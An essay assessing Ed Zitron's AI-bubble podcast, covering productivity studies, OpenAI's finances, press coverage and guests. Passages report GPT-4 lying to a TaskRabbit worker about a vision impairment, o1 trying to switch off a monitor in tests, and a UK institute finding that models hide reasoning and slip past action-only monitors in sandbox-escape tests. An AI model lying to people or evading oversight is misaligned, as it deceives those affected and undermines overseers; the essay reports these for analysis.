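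But paying for a tool doesn't prove that it raises output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is one step in making software, and somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. A 30 percent rise in releases is big by ordinary standards, but much smaller than a programmer would guess from the amount of new code. That supports the show's claim that AI can make people feel more productive than they are.

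Zitron (2026), in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*, says that companies are already capping their AI spending after several of them used up a year's token budget in a few months. He blames foolish managers and expects much of this use to disappear now that firms pay by the token. Some of it probably will. But companies with caps still spend money on AI, and employees can use up a budget because they find a tool useful as well as because they waste tokens.

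### Overvalued or useless?

On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Jon Bateman asked Zitron whether believing in a bubble requires believing that the technology is bad, or whether the technology can be sound and the investment a mania. Zitron called it a multifaceted question and said that a person can think the technology "sucks" without hating it.

The dot-com crash shows that a bubble can form around a good product. In the late 1990s investors correctly expected the internet to be enormous but misjudged which companies would profit. Piper cites Pets.com, which failed while the internet grew even bigger than people had imagined. If AI followed the same pattern, OpenAI could fail and shareholders could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, but people would still use LLMs at work. Luu similarly argues that a crash would change who gets rich but would not undo what the models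 can already do.

Zitron and Piper both reject the comparison with the dot-com bubble, but for opposite reasons. Zitron thinks it makes AI look better than it is. In IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’* he says that the industry is desperate for people to believe the comparison, because it implies that the data centers will be useful infrastructure afterwards. Piper thinks the comparison is too harsh, because AI already has customers who get their money's worth, whereas many dot-com companies were selling a hope.

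She then sketches the bubble argument she wishes Zitron would make. The United States spends around $250 billion a year on the salaries of software engineers and testers, so a tool that makes them more productive is worth a great deal. But it is probably not worth the whole planned build-out unless AI keeps improving and spreads to other work. Evans (2026), an analyst who writes a technology newsletter, reported in February that the four big platform companies had just announced $650 billion of AI investment and that investors were already worrying about whether such spending would pay off. That sum is more than two and a half times what the country spends each year on those salaries.

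A reader commented on Piper's article that it hardly matters whether one person gets $100 of value from Claude if society as a whole pays far more than it gets back. This is a better argument than most of Zitron's, and it works even if everything Piper says about her subscription is true.

### Revenue and costs

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) takes the figure from the Wall Street Journal. Many outlets had reported $70 billion in September. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, which is how Anthropic counts its own partner sales.

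Zitron has warned listeners about headline figures like this for years, and the warning was justified here because a choice of accounting method made the company look 40 percent bigger. But that doesn't mean the revenue is imaginary. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That averages $3.3 billion a month, while $50 billion a year implies $4.2 billion a month. The two figures are consistent if sales climbed during the quarter and then leveled off.

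His case is stronger on costs. In the same quarter, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

Zitron says that ChatGPT subscriptions, "like every LLM product", are deeply unprofitable. As evidence, he cites customers on a $200-a-month plan who used $1,000 to $2,000 worth of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in a week. Piper compares them to the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, who cost more than they pay while the typical guest is profitable. Data on heavy users alone doesn't show whether OpenAI has enough light users to offset those losses.

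The research group Epoch AI tried to settle the question for one model by adding up what GPT-5 earned and cost over its whole life. As Piper summarizes the study, OpenAI made money running GPT-5 for customers, but too little to repay the cost of training it before the next model replaced it. That contradicts Zitron on inference costs but still leaves OpenAI in trouble. It can't stop training new models, because its customers could move to Anthropic or Google, and each new model has only a short time to earn back what it cost. Piper thinks the race could easily bankrupt the loser, and perhaps both companies. She finds it frustrating that Zitron can't use this argument, because he is committed to the view that nothing the companies do makes money.

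Zitron's own estimate of the market has changed. He told Vanity Fair that LLMs, without the "insane financialization", were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. In the 2026 *Hater's Guide*, he says the whole industry's actual revenue has "barely reached $100 billion" in 2026. He means this as a small number, and it is small compared with $650 billion of investment.

### The "cult" of AI risk

Zitron's episode on the AI safety movement followed Jacob Coxon's warning that people inside the labs expect catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, addressed the question directly that month. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports his personal estimate that the risk of human extinction within a decade is above 10 percent, along with a judgment that current models are low-risk.

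The number is one person's opinion, and nobody can check it the way Luu checked the forecast about Gemini. But Hubinger separates present models from future ones, and Zitron misses this distinction when he replies that today's AI is badly made cloud software. Even if he is right about today's AI, we may learn little from that about the systems of 2030. He is confident about those because he believes LLMs have more or less stopped improving, which is the part of his case that has held up worst.

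Other evidence doesn't depend on what people in AI labs believe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute says no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

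These models were following instructions, just as OpenAI's were in the Hugging Face attack, so the tests don't show an AI with plans of its own. In *Bursting Bubbles* Zitron accepts that LLMs are now a dangerous tool for ordinary cybercriminals, and adds that they don't have to be sentient or go "rogue" for this to be true. He is right about that, but the institute's findings are no less worrying, because a monitor that can't detect what a model is doing will miss an attack whether or not a criminal ordered it.

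## Journalists, guests and the spread of the argument

Zitron holds tech reporters partly responsible for the boom because he thinks they repeat what AI companies tell them. In his September 2025 guide to arguing with boosters, he used an example from Kevin Roose of the New York Times and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. The two host *Hard Fork*, the podcast that beat *Better Offline* at the iHeart awards. Both had told the story that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, hired a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

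### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The story comes from GPT-4's system card, a safety document that OpenAI appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test whether early versions of the model could copy themselves to other computers and acquire resources on their own. In the TaskRabbit example, which takes up only a few lines of the card, the model messages a worker, who asks whether the customer is a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model writes that it should not reveal that it is a robot and should make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment, and the worker sends the answer.

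Cox retold the exchange almost line by line for Vice in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about AI doing unexpected things, that media reports at first treated the exchange as a chilling sign that a model could act by itself.

ARC's testing team, now a separate organization called METR, had not expected so much attention and later published a log of the exchange. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the researchers' prompt told the model to hire a human. The job was to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee but makes new customers solve one first. The prompt also gave the model a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. ARC had no browsing tool yet, so a researcher carried out the model's typed commands and described the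 screen to it.

The model offered $20 and picked a worker, who had the account ready 16 minutes after saying hello. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that reasoning with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but the site required a second puzzle, and the worker asked about the robot. After the model gave its excuse, the worker solved the puzzle and received a five-star review and a 10 percent tip. By the time the model returned to log in, the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the researcher stopped to avoid pestering the worker again.

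The popular version gets the frightening part wrong. GPT-4 did not come up with the idea of hiring someone, needed a hint to go back to the worker, and never logged in. But the story was not entirely fabricated. The worker and the money were real, and ARC's log shows that the model itself wrote the claim about a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues also conclude that the model chose to lie. The false name had already presented the model as a person, which makes the lie less surprising, but nobody told it to claim bad eyesight.

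It is also an odd example of reporters repeating a company's claims, because OpenAI claimed less than the press did. In the same part of the system card, OpenAI reported that ARC had found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. Elsewhere it warned that its examples were cherry-picked. Reporters writing in March 2023 could not have learned about the researcher's hint from the card, because OpenAI left it out. But the card included the main result, that the model failed, and listed getting people on TaskRabbit to do simple tasks among the things ARC tested, so reporters could see that hiring someone was part of the test.

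Cal Newport made a broader version of the complaint in February 2026 on Better Offline's *Hater Season*, where he and Zitron criticized what they called "vibe reporting", in which a journalist places unrelated quotes side by side so that readers draw a conclusion the journalist never has to defend. One example was coverage that linked Amazon's layoffs to AI when, they said, the company had hired too many people during the pandemic. They also objected to stories that play up a creepy edge case without explaining the technical setup, which fairly describes how many people heard about the TaskRabbit worker. Zitron does not always meet this standard himself. He guesses that OpenAI counts free usage as revenue, though he admits he has no proof, and so leads listeners to a conclusion in much the same way.

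### Newton's essay and the replies

Newton had criticized the skeptics before the September 2025 episode. In December 2024, after attending an AI conference in Berkeley, he divided AI's critics into two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that people outside the industry tend to think AI is "fake and sucks", while people who build or study it tend to think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp.

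The skeptical position Newton describes is very close to the one on *Better Offline*, though he does not name Zitron. He says the skeptics believe that LLMs have permanent flaws, that making them bigger brings smaller and smaller gains, and that Silicon Valley will probably never get its money back. He also complains about people who keep announcing "a big bubble about to pop". The only skeptic he singles out is Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had predicted that generative AI would soon fail.

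Some of Newton's evidence is weak. He treats the industry's plan to spend $250 billion the following year as a sign that it had seen something real, although he admits that investors misjudged clean energy in the 2000s and cryptocurrency more recently. His better argument is that skeptics focus on "the floor" of what AI can do while its makers keep raising the ceiling. Marcus had collected questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 answered them correctly. Marcus told Newton that companies may train new models on the examples critics publish, so a model can pass the old test and still fail a slight variation. Such training may explain some of the improvement on Marcus's questions, but it cannot explain the progress since then on long, varied pieces of work, which supports Newton's argument.

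He was also more careful than the TaskRabbit story suggests. He reported that OpenAI's new model o1 had tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5 percent of certain tests, but told readers that OpenAI had given it free rein to misbehave and that there was probably no reason to panic.

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, conceding that some of the essay was "dead-on" but calling it one of the most poorly considered things Newton had written. Benjamin Riley thought two camps were far too few and counted at least nine. He placed Willison among the "technical" skeptics, who want to understand what the models can do as well as where they fail. Willison (2024) was happy with the label.

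Dave Karpf, who generally admires Newton's reporting, answered him in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. Karpf admits that a search of his posts would turn up something like "AI is fake and it sucks", but his serious view is that AI is dangerous because it doesn't work as advertised. He compares it to ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to locate gunfire. In 2012 the New York Times assumed the system worked and discussed whether such surveillance was a good idea. By 2024 the paper had reported an audit that found the system wasted police officers' time. Karpf says police departments had spent millions on it and harassed innocent people because of its errors.

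This separates two questions that Newton had treated as one. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with unreliable software will hurt patients even if the software is impressive and gets better every year. Zitron would agree, but he usually goes further and says the product has little use, which is harder to defend.

Karpf also argues that powerful people deserve the least forgiveness for wrong predictions, because their forecasts raise money and shape policy. Elon Musk can promise self-driving cars every year for a decade, and Sam Altman can say that AI will "solve all of physics", and neither has to give anything back when it doesn't happen. By that standard, Zitron's failed forecasts matter less than Altman's. That seems right for deciding whom reporters should investigate first, but a listener deciding whether to believe a forecast should consider the forecaster's record, however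 powerful the forecaster is.

Paris Marx was harsher in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, accusing Newton of attacking a position that few skeptics hold and saying that several stories on his list of AI successes do not show what he claims. Marx also brings up cryptocurrency. Newton had said in January 2024 that he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about it, because so much of what he wrote was irrelevant or concerned things on which people lost money. Marx argues that tech journalists usually get too close to an industry and discover too late that its critics were right. That history is a good reason to check Newton's sources, but AI may be useful even if he was wrong about crypto.

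Zitron replied a few months after the essay by attacking Newton's and Roose's motives. He accused them of running a cynical marketing campaign, as he said Newton had done for the metaverse and Roose for a set of penguin-themed digital collectibles. He repeated the charge against Roose in the April 2026 episode with Adam Becker, calling him a "shill" who used to promote crypto. The TaskRabbit complaint is far better criticism because anyone can compare the story with the log, whereas outsiders can't test a claim about motives.

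### What the guests add

Of the podcast's guests, Daron Acemoglu took the bubble argument furthest into economics. He shared the Nobel prize in economics a few months after his July 2024 interview, and Zitron published an edited transcript of the interview in *Rot Economics*.

Acemoglu strengthened Zitron's complaint about growth with an example. He explained that if he spends $1,000 hacking into Zitron's computer and Zitron spends $2,000 on defenses, GDP rises by $3,000 though society has gained nothing. Growth figures can therefore look healthy while an industry makes things that people would be better off without.

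He also agreed that generative AI was bad at automating work, and thought it was best used to find, summarize and check information. A bank's phone line can already read a customer's balance from a database, and adding a language model would only introduce mistakes. He expected companies to try this anyway, because journalists and shareholders kept asking executives about their AI plans.

But Acemoglu would not agree that a collapse was coming. When Zitron asked whether there was a bubble, he replied, "Define a bubble." Zitron asked instead whether generative AI was a trillion-dollar industry. Acemoglu thought it could add a trillion dollars or more to the economy over time if people used it well, though he didn't think they were on course to do so. He said the AI companies might do fine anyway, because one of them could take the search market from Google without giving users anything much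 better, or persuade businesses to buy tools that don't help them. He expected running costs to fall somewhat. He saw no threat to the tech giants' survival, because none of them was committed to generative AI and all had other businesses.

The last point needs updating because four of those companies announced $650 billion of AI investment in early 2026, though they still have their other businesses. Acemoglu's distinction between a useful product and a profitable one is also a problem for Zitron, who tends to treat uselessness as a reason to expect bankruptcy. Many companies make money from products that do their customers little good, as Zitron's own theory of the rot economy describes.

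The three Glasgow philosophers gave the show an academic definition of "bullshit", a word it already used freely. Zitron opened his episode on the Goldman Sachs report by announcing "bullshit week". The notes to Cool Zone Media's *The Academics That Think ChatGPT Is BS* describe the philosophers' paper as one of the "most enjoyable and prescient" ever written. Their argument is about whether a chatbot aims at the truth, but it implies little about whether OpenAI can pay its bills.

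Cory Doctorow and Brian Merchant, who both write about the power of tech companies, joined Zitron in a Los Angeles studio in August 2024 to discuss what had turned the industry away from innovation and how people might reverse the change. Molly White (2024), known for documenting the crypto industry's failures, called their conversation one of the best podcast episodes she had heard in a long time and recommended it to anyone in despair about the internet. Karpf quotes Merchant asking people to "be nervous for the right reasons" about AI.

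Doctorow came back for a panel in Seattle, which the show aired in November 2025 and, according to Better Offline (2026), repeated the following May. He urged the audience to act as citizens. With Doctorow, the show moves from whether the companies will fail to what the public should do about them, a question that would remain even if the bubble never burst.

Working reporters often appear on the show, even though Zitron is so rude about their profession. Besides Allison Morrow and the others on the April 2025 panel, he has had on Mike Isaac of the New York Times, where Roose also works, and Kylie Robison, who has covered AI for the Verge. Zitron's quarrel is therefore with particular reporters and habits, and much of his own evidence comes from other reporters' findings.

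Very few guests defend AI. Acemoglu came closest among the well-known ones, and Newport has granted that language models suit coding tools, but neither believes in the boom. The show does not seem to regularly invite heavy AI users who think it is worth the money, or people from leading labs, so Zitron rarely has to answer their best arguments on his own program.

Zitron does meet opposition as a guest on other shows. In June, on Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were deliberately deceiving the public and that subscription prices hid the real cost of their products. The host, Eric Newcomer, pushed back throughout. Listeners who want to hear the argument challenged will probably learn more from an interview like this than from another panel of people who agree.

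### From public radio to Jon Stewart

Zitron's early appearances were mostly for audiences that already distrusted the tech industry. One was the March 2024 interview with Marx, which The Nation also carried, under the title *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron* (2024). They discussed the public's disillusionment with tech in general.

Zitron appeared on public radio in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken American investors with a cheap chatbot. On January 29, *On the Media*, a program about journalism, released WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* (2025), a 44-minute interview billed as an explanation of how DeepSeek threatened to burst the American AI bubble. Zitron had been predicting trouble for nine months, and the DeepSeek news made his argument timely. The interview fits awkwardly with his comments at the Seattle panel in Better Offline's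 *Cory Doctorow and Ed Zitron on Enshittification and the Rot Economy*, where he dismissed competition with China as an excuse for spending and said there was no development to be made "that is not being made in America".

In 2026 he reached a more general audience. The Guardian featured him in January. During the Iran war he returned to the podcast of Defector, a sports and culture site, for the episode *A Feast Of Sludge With Ed Zitron*. The hosts, who had just discussed a football scandal, asked him about the military's use of AI as well as the bubble. He appeared on MS NOW, CNBC and the BBC between June and October, and on Jon Stewart's podcast on October 28.

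Stewart had already interviewed Acemoglu and another MIT economist, David Autor, about AI in April (The Singju Post, 2026). They mainly discussed AI taking white-collar jobs and concentrating power in a few companies, and remedies such as wage insurance. The discussion was based on the assumption that the technology would work well enough to do those things. Zitron had the opposite worry, that companies are wrecking jobs and budgets for something that doesn't work. Both views are critical of the AI companies, so a program can book guests who hold each of them without having been persuaded by either.

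### Audience and influence

Zitron's clearest audience figures are for the newsletter, which had more than 50,000 subscribers in February 2025 and 105,000 by November 2026. On a page aimed at advertisers, he says 55 to 60 percent of subscribers open an issue, which would be about 58,000 to 63,000 people. He has an obvious reason to present the numbers well, and some email programs count a message as opened when nobody has read it. It is still a large audience for very long articles about data-center finance. His book, *Why Everything Stopped Working*, is due from Penguin Random House in 2027.

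The podcast seems to have no published download figure. App chart rankings are a poor substitute because they compare shows over a short period without showing how many people listened. Ratings and membership of the show's Reddit forum, r/BetterOffline, measure enthusiasm, and people can join the forum because they read the newsletter or dislike AI, without ever playing an episode. In an advertisement at the start of the Doctorow panel, iHeart claims to be twice as large as the next two podcasters combined, but that covers its whole catalog and is no better a guide to this show's audience.

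Even with a good download figure, the podcast's influence would be hard to separate from the newsletter's. Zitron uses the same material in both, often within days, and sends each audience to the other. The Acemoglu transcript begins with an invitation to listen instead. MIT's *Rot Economics* (2024), a listing of that interview, gives the newsletter version's title as the podcast's name. A producer who books Zitron may have heard the show, read an article or seen him on another program. The idea he became known for, the rot economy, appeared in the newsletter before the podcast existed.

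Other people were also making the case. In June 2024 Goldman Sachs published a report that included the doubts of Jim Covello, its head of equity research, and of Acemoglu, who had yet to appear on the show. Zitron built an episode on it. Read's *The AI backlash backlash* traces the public's turn against AI partly to products that turned out to be useless, which people could discover for themselves. The companies' own announcements also gave investors reason to worry about AI spending in early 2026.

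Better evidence of influence would be an effect that only the podcast could have caused, such as listeners in a survey changing their minds after hearing it, or a politician repeating a claim that began in an episode. Without that, the bookings show only that editors and producers found Zitron a vivid spokesman for a doubt that was already spreading. He can explain a cloud-computing contract to people who would never read one, with a humor and anger seldom found in an investment bank's research.
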